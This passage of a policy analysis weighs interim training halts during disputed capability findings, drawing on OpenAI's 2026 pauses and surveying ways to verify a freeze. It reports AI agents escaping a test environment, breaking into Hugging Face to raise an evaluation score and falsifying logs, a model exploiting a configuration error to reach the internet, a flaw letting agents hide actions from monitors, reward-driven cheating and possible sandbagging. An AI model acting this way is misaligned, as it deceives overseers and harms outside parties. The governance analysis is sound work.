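OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, and it's easy to run them together. The table separates them.

| Work that stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
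| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July | Case by case | The incident |
| RL training of the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | OpenAI gave no start date | After two weeks, by 18 August | The incident, in the fullest account |
| Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements | 7 August | Case by case; much was still paused on 18 August | Astra might be at the Critical level |
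| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | OpenAI gave no start date | 28 August | The training environment needed higher safety and security standards |

On 1 September, OpenAI linked the two-week pause specifically to an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It said the purpose of the pause was to harden the training infrastructure. Its post of 18 August had mentioned both the incident and the possible Critical finding, and this is the pause that people most often attribute to Astra's test results.

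The timing supports the later account. Days before the Astra announcement, an OpenAI engineer told the Black Hat security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. So only the restriction of 7 August was clearly a response to the unresolved finding.

That restriction was a partial freeze. Astra training and evaluations could continue if they met the new requirements, which included isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, having previously required monitoring only for RL training and evaluations. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing used by the monitored work by roughly 20%, and said the wider security programme had caused "great cost and delays to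 frontier research".

Meanwhile, specialists continued the evaluation by testing Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the sandbox (the sealed area meant to contain web pages) and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the joint laboratory, a 25-day wait would end on day 65.

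The confirmation didn't lead to a longer stop. In the same post, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a group of testers. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, evaluators gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measured whether people could contain or misuse the model rather than how well it could hack, which had been the question on 7 August.

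OpenAI likewise restarted the large RL run on 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical finding, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. The company may have privately decided by then whether Astra was Critical, but its stated condition for restarting was better protection, which it could have met without making that decision.

It's also unclear how far this run had got. OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August, then said on 1 September that it had "restarted" the run. Holding back a run that hasn't begun costs much less than stopping one on day 40, so this case is weak evidence of whether a developer would accept an interim halt mid-training.

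### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

Read literally, the Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to halt on 7 August, because the company hadn't found that Astra had reached Critical. The extra security roughly matched the framework's rule for a model that OpenAI expects to reach that level. Axios reported the slowdown as something the framework required.

OpenAI's actions can also be read less favorably. If it had followed the past practice described in its Frontier Governance Framework and treated the unresolved finding as a threshold crossing, it would have had to halt all development of Astra, but it allowed some to continue.

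In a post on 18 August, OpenAI said only that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote the same day that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point. She reported the determination two weeks early. If her account were accurate, a partial pause would look like a breach, although she doesn't accuse OpenAI of one.

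Even if the duty to halt applied, it would have lasted only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards. The company listed several new controls on 7 August and was still defining and introducing others over the following weeks. It never said when it considered the list complete, so an outsider can't show that OpenAI broke the rule, and the company can't easily show that it complied.

By the time OpenAI confirmed the Critical level, it considered the safeguards sufficient, so the order to halt did not stop any work. Work had stopped only earlier, while the finding was in doubt and the company had the most discretion.

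The commentators quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) focused more on whether the pause set a good precedent than on whether it followed the text. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought it could guide how laboratories handle safety concerns. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called it a legitimate effort and argued that more researchers would have left without it. But he expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend.

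On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies may have been right, since their models and security differed. But each was judging its own case with a stock market flotation in prospect, and neither had to accept the other's reasoning. A shared interim default would have applied the same rule to both.

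### OpenAI's September pause

The next stoppage was broader and did not involve a capability threshold. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), dates the incident to 20 September, based on OpenAI's report. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites over the summer. 20 September is probably the better date for the immediate trigger.

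OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Nobody needed to agree on how capable the model was, because it had visibly done something it shouldn't have been able to do. An incident is therefore a much easier trigger to apply than a disputed test score, but relying on one means waiting until something has gone wrong.

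During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI also barred internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company disclosed this on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed.

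The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published the results of a pilot review they had done earlier in the year of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes.

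These flaws may not be the ones OpenAI's agents found during the pause, so the statement doesn't show that training resumed too early, but it leaves outsiders relying on OpenAI's word that the repairs worked. A member of the joint laboratory that had agreed to a halt would probably want its own inspectors to check the repairs before the run restarted.

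## What is lost for good if training continues, and what if it stops?

Suppose the joint laboratory keeps training, and on day 62 the final ruling finds that the model had already crossed the threshold on day 40. The laboratory can delete everything it has trained since, but its staff will still know what they learned, the model has produced data and perhaps code, and copies may exist elsewhere. If the laboratory had instead stopped on day 40 and the ruling had cleared the model, it could resume the run from the intact weights, but it would have lost three weeks.

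### What deletion leaves behind

Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted, a problem that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls unsolved. Ordinary training puts many copies of a model on different chips and saves checkpoints. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. A developer could keep a secret copy more easily than an outsider could steal one. An honest developer that deleted everything might still be unable to convince a rival state that it had.

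A stolen copy is also useful to people who could not have trained the model. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

A thief could still steal the weights after a halt, because the engineers save a checkpoint when they stop. If training continues, there is a better model to steal. Security can reduce the risk under either default, and OpenAI strengthened its weight protection and encryption for Astra while the model's hacking level was still in doubt. Barnett would also monitor what a developer runs on its chips as soon as a catastrophically dangerous model exists, but concedes that the weights may have leaked before the monitoring began. If the joint laboratory waits for the final ruling before it starts such monitoring, that unmonitored period lasts as long as the dispute.

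Training methods are harder still to take back. During a run the staff learn which tasks teach the model most, which rewards it learns to exploit and which settings make training unstable, and they can't unlearn this. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is wide and describes the whole field, and three weeks at one laboratory would contribute only a small part of the progress. But the joint laboratory employs people from several states, and some of them may take what they learned home to national programmes that the charter doesn't cover.

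The model's output can also outlast the model. During an RL run, the model makes many attempts at its tasks, and the training system scores them. The successful attempts can be used as worked examples to train another model, so some of the weights' value can survive an order to delete them. Drafters can address this more easily than know-how, because they can require the laboratory to log the data from the first contested finding onwards and delete it with the weights. It is still just as hard to prove that nobody kept a copy.

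If the lab deploys the model internally, it also keeps whatever research its staff did with it. If they used the day-50 version to write software or design experiments, they still have the results after deleting it. That could be a lot of work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This self-reported figure measures who writes the code, not how fast the research goes. Engineers can hand nearly all their coding to a model and still spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic's policy threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed, which can't be determined from the share of code Claude writes.

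Barnett is also concerned that a model able to automate AI research could speed up algorithmic progress just by being used, with no further training. If the day-40 checkpoint is already that capable, halting the run while staff keep using the checkpoint would leave much of the danger in place.

### What a model does before anyone rules on it

The parties also can't reverse a model's actions in the outside world. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. According to Axios, the agents were trying to score higher on a hacking evaluation. Voice of America cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

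Deleting every model involved would not have undone the intrusion. The incident also weakens the common argument that training can continue by default because the parties can always act before release. The agents carried out the intrusion inside a developer's testing programme. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that, based on retrospective tests, the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the agents were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been in released products, because the laboratory's protections were weaker.

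The break-in only partly supports an interim halt, because it happened during an evaluation. Most proposals for a halt would let evaluations continue, since the evaluators need them to resolve the dispute. If a charter stopped training on day 40 but then allowed a hacking test in a poorly isolated environment, the risk of a break-in would be the same.

### How much capability can a dispute cover?

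METR's measure of task length, the time horizon, gives a rough guide. If the horizon of the best models doubles every four months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/4}$$

The table shows this alongside the fall in the computing needed for a given capability, at the slow and fast ends of the range Barnett cites.

| Length of dispute | Growth in time horizon | Fall in computing needed, slow estimate | Fall in computing needed, fast estimate |
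|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3 times | 60 times |

A ten-hour horizon would become about 12 hours after one month, 17 after three and 80 after a year. At that rate, the horizon would grow little during a dispute of a few weeks, but a year-long dispute could make the original finding irrelevant.

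However, the trend compares the best model of one season with the best of the next, which may have a different design, more pretraining and better tasks. It doesn't predict how much one model gains between day 40 and day 62 of one run. A model can improve much faster than the trend during a single run, or hardly at all.

The S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL runs on small models is better evidence. In the earlier example where day 40 falls on the steep part of the curve, half of the run's remaining gains come in the first three weeks of the dispute. A ruling that takes 80 days comes after the run has finished, when only the use of the model can still be stopped.

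The evaluators' uncertainty may be larger than any of this. Depending on how METR scored cheating, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of about 24, equal to about 18 months of growth at a four-month doubling time. In a three-week dispute, the parties could easily be more wrong about the model's current capability than about how much it will improve. A developer can argue that three more weeks hardly matter next to an error of that size, and a worried member state can reply that the model might already be far over the threshold.

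### What a halt costs

Pausing a run leaves the model, the data and the staff's knowledge intact. Engineers can use the time to fix faults, analyse the results so far and prepare the next set of tasks, so the run may go faster when it resumes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects something similar under agreements with a fixed end date, where developers who are confident that the limits will lapse could spend the wait preparing for a burst of development. Catching up in this way recovers some of the laboratory's lost time, but it also reduces the delay that the worried party wanted. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on capability restraint in a personal capacity, lists such a build-up of postponed progress among the ways a slowdown can do harm, because society may not have adapted when the progress arrives.

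Computing time lost while chips sit idle can't be recovered, and its direct cost is the number of chips times the price of a chip-hour times the hours lost. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a 22-day halt would waste about $11 million on 10,000 chips and about $106 million on 100,000. These are upper limits at that price, since the laboratory could use the chips for other work, such as safety tests, smaller experiments or serving customers. It would lose the full amount if a rule switched off the whole cluster, but might lose much less if the rule stopped only the disputed run.

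OpenAI's experience doesn't provide a better estimate. The company gave no figure for the cost in its August post, and attributed it to the engineering needed to meet its new security standards. A developer that paused a run for three weeks and changed nothing else would have different costs.

The harm from delaying useful work is harder to estimate. OpenAI says that when it tested Astra on recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, the model found two more that nobody had known about, and the company began reporting them to the maintainers. An attacker may find a flaw like that before anyone fixes it, and a hospital that loses its records as a result won't get them back even if a tribunal later clears the model. Defenders outside OpenAI's first group of testers also had to wait for Astra's most advanced abilities. Still, Astra found those two flaws in an evaluation, which a halt on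 training wouldn't have prevented. A training halt deprives defenders of the flaws that the day-62 model could have found but the day-40 model can't.

Medical benefits raise the same issue over a longer period. If a model eventually helps researchers find a treatment, a three-week halt may delay it by about three weeks, and some patients will die in that time. Carlsmith accepts that delaying the benefits of advanced AI is a real loss to people alive today, but still thinks a wiser civilisation would use a good deal of restraint. Nobody on day 40 can tell whether this run will lead to a treatment, and because years of trials follow a discovery, a delay of weeks may not make the treatment arrive any later. The delay to treatments is a much stronger objection to a halt with no end date than to a three-week one.

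Staff may also leave, whether training stops or continues, taking skills that the laboratory can't restore from a checkpoint. The limited evidence on this is mixed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom thought that more researchers would have quit OpenAI if it hadn't paused, and Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, for an international framework that could slow development. But signing a petition doesn't show that they would stay through an idle month, and researchers who wanted to train models might move to a rival during a long halt.

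### The argument from competition

Developers and governments most fear losing their lead. A halt at one laboratory reduces the danger only if nobody else builds an equally capable model in the meantime. If a less careful rival does, the dangerous model exists anyway, and the laboratory that stopped has less influence over what happens next. Anthropic used this reasoning when it gave up its unconditional pause. Many people who want a slowdown accept it too. *Pacing the Frontier*, which some of them signed, says that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone.

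Governments make a similar case about other states. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. There is also a lot of money behind this position, since companies tied to expectations about AI make up about 40% of the US stock market, according to Axios.

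People who care only about safety can also make the competition argument, and their version is harder to dismiss. A developer that is well ahead has time to slow down when it finds something alarming, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". The size of the lead limits that time, so each week the joint laboratory stops for an inconclusive finding leaves it one week less for a clear one later. Finke takes American models to be around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Ten halts of 22 days would use up that lead, and a charter under which any evaluator's report stops training could easily produce ten.

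A single 22-day halt would use up only about a tenth of a seven-month lead, assuming the laboratory makes no progress while it waits and its rivals don't speed up. A three-month halt would use up over 40%, and an indefinite one would eliminate the lead. The competition argument is therefore weak against a single short halt with a firm deadline, though it is strong against repeated or open-ended halts.

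It also matters which rivals are outside the agreement. Finke considers an agreement that includes China and the NATO countries, where the threat comes from a state that was well behind and then acquires enough chips for a large training run. That state would still need a data centre to put them in. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, which is why Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving the agreement. A three-week halt would end before such a newcomer could finish building. A rival with a working data centre doesn't have to wait, so this reply doesn't apply to an agreement that leaves out the United States or China.

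### Would rivals stop together?

A halt that binds the main rivals equally would largely preserve the gap between them. Whether they would agree to one depends on what each expects the other to do. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, where two hunters do best by catching a stag together, and each hunts a hare only if he expects the other to hunt one too.

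Carlsmith's example involves two countries that could build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%, and if the rival does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it falls to 10%. Carlsmith made these numbers up to illustrate the logic. Count extinction as 0 and a future led by your own country as 1. If the rival is going to rush, holding back can't be worth more than 0.4 to you, while getting there first is worth 0.5, so you should rush as well. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9m, where m is the value you put on a future that neither country dominates. Holding back is better when

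$$0.9m > 0.5, \quad \text{or } m > 0.56$$

A country has no reason to break a mutual halt if it values the shared future more than about 56% as much as a future it would lead itself. This differs from a true prisoner's dilemma, in which it would always have a reason to break the halt.

This is a useful correction to the claim that competition makes restraint irrational, but it depends on both governments believing that the danger is real. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government which doesn't believe this may rush regardless, and may not even want a mutual slowdown. In Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that it had some bad elements and that people had to watch it. The example also concerns a race to superintelligence. Over just three weeks, the gain from cheating on a halt would be much smaller, and so would the danger if both sides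 kept training.

Each side would need to know that the other had stopped training. Barnett discusses monitoring that could distinguish training from the ordinary running of models, but thinks it still has to advance beyond prototypes before it could withstand a hostile state. A cruder option is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors look. That would be convincing, but it would also stop every useful service running on those chips, a disruption that would be tolerable for days but painful if it lasted months. Barnett points to the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. He doubts that today's leaders would accept the same for AI, particularly at military data centres.

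A short halt, such as one of 22 days, doesn't require governments to restrict AI research. Such restrictions are one of the hardest parts of a longer halt, because verifying what researchers are working on is far harder than verifying that a machine is off. Barnett expects that governments would need them to restrain progress for more than a few months, since better methods would otherwise make any limit on computing less effective.

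A pause is easier to verify at the joint laboratory because its member states already have people inside who can see that the run has stopped, but members can't see what the others are doing at home. A member with its own national programme could press for a halt at the laboratory and carry on training elsewhere. The competition argument therefore applies among the members too, unless the charter covers their national runs.

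### The US-China dialogue

The US and China, the two countries best placed to agree on a mutual halt, held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

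On 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent raised expectations a little by saying that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common testing methods would help in threshold disputes because rivals who test the same way have less to disagree about.

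Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, that understanding didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work.

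Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Nothing announced so far commits either country to stop a training run. Days before the summit, the US had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

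Drafters therefore can't treat a mutual halt as an existing safeguard, though the United States and China might one day negotiate one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

The incident channel is the part closest to working. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on events that cause serious physical or economic harm. An unauthorised intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might well qualify, but the report on day 40 probably wouldn't, because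 all that has happened so far is a disagreement between two teams of evaluators.

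## What can be frozen without stopping everything?

If the test results from day 40 are inconclusive, the joint laboratory's two evaluation teams have to run the model again, try different prompts and perhaps train it a little. An order stopping all work on the model would also stop this testing, which is the main argument for a partial freeze over a full halt.

Drafters could easily forbid some of this testing by accident if the charter banned "all training" during a dispute. Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model, training it briefly on a narrow set of tasks, to find out whether it has been deliberately underperforming. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, recommends this for models that may be hiding their skill at AI research. The group thinks the method would probably work but offers no experimental evidence.

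More testing can settle a dispute about what a model can do, as it did for Astra. It's less useful when the teams agree on what the model did but disagree on how to score it. METR got three different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because it scored cheating in different ways, and more attempts wouldn't have shown which scoring rule a charter was meant to use. In a dispute like that, a full halt would mean losing very little evidence.

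### Stopping RL while evaluation continues

Stopping RL keeps the model from becoming more capable, but the day-40 model can still be stolen or misused, or break out of a badly isolated test.

Inspectors may struggle to tell RL from evaluation because in both, the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Only RL then uses the scores to update the weights, so inspectors need to look for those updates.

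*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests whether physical signals from running chips can reveal updates to a model. The researchers recorded 17 models during inference (running a model without changing it) and during several kinds of fine-tuning. They also disguised some of the training, for example by slowing it down or surrounding the updates with inference. Even then, a single update could remain visible. This is encouraging, since an RL run also has long stretches of inference between updates. But the researchers didn't record an RL run, and the result holds only for the set-ups they tested.

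The power draw of a whole data centre may also help distinguish training from inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as a regular, repeating load and inference as an irregular one, because the mix of user requests changes at every step. In the simulation, inference produced the stronger signal in the relevant frequency band, but training stood out about ten times more sharply. The researchers had to build the inference model themselves, so the power draw of a real cluster full of evaluations could be harder to interpret.

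Inspectors could instead make large-scale training impractically slow by limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Groups training one model together have to exchange gradients, the proposed adjustments to its weights, which take up as much space as the model itself. For inference, they only need to exchange text, which takes up far less space.

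Their worked example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on groups of 128 chips that process a batch of training data every 6.2 seconds:

$$\frac{405\times10^{9}\ \text{weights}\times 2\ \text{bytes}}{6.2\ \text{seconds}}\approx 131\ \text{GB per second}$$

Inference needs about 85 KB of network traffic per second, roughly 1.5 million times less than training. Better methods of distributed training might cut training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB per second. A limit of 125 KB per second would still make that training about 100 times slower.

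Loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so the laboratory would need occasional fast transfers, with inspectors watching. Scher and Thiergart offer the figures only as an illustration. The limit could keep the main run from continuing at full scale, but inspectors would need another way to control fine-tuning jobs small enough to fit inside one group of chips.

### Smaller runs and a cap on compute

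A charter could pause the largest training run and let smaller ones continue, as OpenAI did in August 2026. This avoids the jump in capability that the largest run might produce, but staff could still learn better methods from the smaller runs or combine several of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training might let sets of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so the limit should apply to the laboratory's total compute.

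Alternatively, the disputed run could continue with a fixed limit on extra computing. In the earlier example, where the model has made half its eventual gain by day 40, 10% more computing would take it to 55% of that gain. Another 22 days of training would take it to 71%. A cap limits how much more capable the model can become, but it doesn't help if the day-40 model is already too dangerous.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcing such caps through the chips themselves, for example with a built-in limit on operations. It acknowledges that some of these mechanisms aren't ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. It also notes that any fixed cap becomes outdated as algorithms improve, though this matters much less over three weeks than over three years.

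Without special chips, inspectors would have to count chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart describe a register of everything a data centre's chips do. Inspectors re-run a sample of the work on machines both sides trust, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Inspectors have to account for nearly all of a cluster's chip time. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 5.28 million chip-hours in 22 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 264,000 are left unexplained, and the small-model run that Khatri and colleagues used to test their forecast took only about 100,000. To rule out a run of that size, inspectors would have to account for just over 98% of the chip-hours. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on secure devices that would certify a chip's work, similarly concludes that a data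 centre can show what it hasn't done only by accounting for nearly all its significant workloads.

### Removing tools and network access

Cutting off a model's access to tools and the internet reduces the risk of another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. Stopping RL wouldn't reduce that risk, since that intrusion happened during an evaluation. But a model without internet access can still become more capable if training continues, and an employee can still steal its weights.

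OpenAI cut off code execution and internet tools in July, then fairly quickly restored a more restricted way to run code. It designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. A research model still gained limited access in September through a configuration error, so inspectors shouldn't rely on a description of the controls.

Inspectors can test the controls by simulating attacks from inside the restricted environment. They could also record what enters and leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all of a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust. This could help inspectors match the traffic to the work the laboratory declared, but the paper leaves open how to decide whether that work was allowed.

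In a dispute about hacking, a complete ban on tools would also keep evaluators from gathering evidence, because they can't test whether a model can break into a browser without giving it access to one. The charter should let them use copies of real systems in a sealed environment.

### Forbidding internal deployment for AI research

If the disputed threshold concerns automated AI research, stopping internal deployment may matter more than stopping the training run, because it prevents staff from using the day-40 model to build its successor. The model can still improve if RL continues, and staff can continue their research with older models.

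AI Futures Project suggests a simple rule that would let a developer use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to look at what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice.

The joint laboratory's inspectors would have an easier job because they would only need to watch the one disputed model. They could check which accounts have access to it and read the logs. Exceptions for safety research would make this harder, since a model that debugs a safety experiment can debug a training run in the same session. AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if the exceptions made the rule too complex or too easy to exploit.

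### Putting the checkpoint under shared keys

The laboratory could encrypt the disputed checkpoint and split the key among its members, so that opening it would take, for example, any four of six. This would stop a single member from secretly resuming the run or taking the model home. It wouldn't help if someone had already made a copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that training involves so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights.

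Evaluators also have to decrypt the model to run it. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can run approved code without revealing the weights to either side. They doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) avoids gathering the weights in one place. Each participant holds only part of the model, and the parts keep changing, so pieces collected at different times don't form a working copy. The design assumes that any attacker has far less computing power than the whole project, which may not be true of a large member state.

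Inspectors can record the checkpoint's hash on day 40 to check that nobody alters it afterwards. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. The members also need to choose the number of keys carefully, because if all six have to agree, any one of them can block the evaluation.

### Which checks could inspectors use today?

Most of the technical methods for checking compliance still need development. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine six methods, three based on chips or monitoring devices and three on people. They expect that states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance much sooner, but they depend on how many people would need to be involved in cheating and how loyal those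 people are.

Their study covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A short fine-tuning job during a three-week dispute would be much harder to catch. But the joint laboratory has staff from several member states on site, and inspectors can combine their reports with access logs and the checkpoint's hash. For now, this combined evidence is probably a better basis for a freeze than power sensors alone.

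### When evaluation becomes a cover for training

If the freeze exempts evaluation, the laboratory could keep training and call it evaluation. It could fine-tune the model repeatedly "for testing" and keep the best version. It could also save the model's successful attempts and train on them once the freeze ends. AI Futures Project sees a similar loophole in a pause that allows companies only to serve outside customers, because they might generate training data in advance.

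A charter could separate the two with limits such as these:

- **Compute:** Evaluators may use up to 1% of the computing that the run has used so far. In the steep-curve example, spending all of it on more RL would take the model from 50% to only 50.5% of its eventual gain.
- **Staff:** People from outside the training team do the fine-tuning. They report to the body that will make the final ruling and don't give the model's attempts to the trainers.
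- **Purpose:** Evaluators register each fine-tuning job beforehand, with the question it should answer. They delete the altered copies after the ruling.
- **Restart:** If the laboratory wins, it resumes from the day-40 checkpoint, and inspectors confirm that the hash matches.

The restart rule imposes little burden and removes much of the reason to cheat, because the main run can't inherit any improvements made during testing. The compute limit is weaker than it looks in the example, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks may improve one dangerous ability much faster than the general curve would predict. A second run could also use the lessons or the saved data.

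AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since most projects do some of both and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. It proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from computing used for safety research, with some exceptions. Companies would then have less reason to disguise other research as safety work, because their competitors would get the results too.

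At the joint laboratory, the members could share evaluation results among themselves instead of publishing instructions for hacking a browser. But a member with its own national AI programme might misuse those results. All members should probably receive the scores, but only the evaluators should see the methods and the model's full attempts.

### Moving the work to a sister run

Suppose the laboratory freezes the disputed run but has a second one under way with a similar model. The engineers can move to the second run and bring their tasks and reward settings. The frozen checkpoint stays as it was on day 40, but the second model reaches the same level a few weeks later.

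A freeze therefore has to cover more than one named run. OpenAI's August restrictions partly did this, because the strictest security rules applied to Astra, models built for cyber work and all other cyber-related workloads at the company. The joint laboratory could freeze any run that starts from the disputed checkpoint, trains on its output or develops the disputed capability. The freeze would also need to cover contractors. AI Futures Project points out that a company could pay an outside firm to generate and grade a model's attempts, then train on them.

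A freeze on one capability can also stop work on others. OpenAI reported that Astra had advanced in both coding and cybersecurity, and a run that teaches a model to repair software may also teach it to attack software. A ban on developing "hacking ability" could therefore stop most of the laboratory's coding research. Freezing named projects is more precise, but the laboratory can start a new project under another name.

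A reasonable compromise would list the affected projects on day 40 and add any other run whose test scores came close to those of the frozen model. To find those runs, inspectors would have to test every substantial run, including some unrelated to the dispute. The charter could also keep the frozen run's staff from moving to similar projects until the ruling, which would delay their use of what they had learned.

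### The Illumina and Grail precedent

European competition law has an example of keeping two companies apart during a dispute. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing systems, wanted to buy Grail, which develops blood tests for cancer. EU merger rules bar companies from completing a deal while the European Commission reviews it, but Illumina completed this one on 18 August 2021, during the investigation. On 29 October the Commission imposed interim measures, which its *Mergers* (2021) describes as the first of their kind.

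Illumina had already offered to keep Grail separate, but the European Commission (2021) found "a number of serious shortcomings" in the offer. The table shows what the Commission ordered and what a similar order could require at the joint laboratory.

| Measure for Illumina and Grail | Possible equivalent at the joint laboratory |
|---|---|
| Independent managers run Grail solely in its own interest | A custodian outside the training team controls the checkpoint |
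| The companies share no confidential business information, with narrow exceptions | The frozen run's staff don't give its data or settings to other projects |
| Illumina continues to fund Grail's operations and development | The laboratory continues to pay the run's staff and keeps enough chips available for a restart |
| The companies deal with each other on normal commercial terms | Other projects get no special access to the frozen model |
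| Grail prepares for the possibility that the merger has to be undone | Engineers prepare both to resume the run and to delete it |

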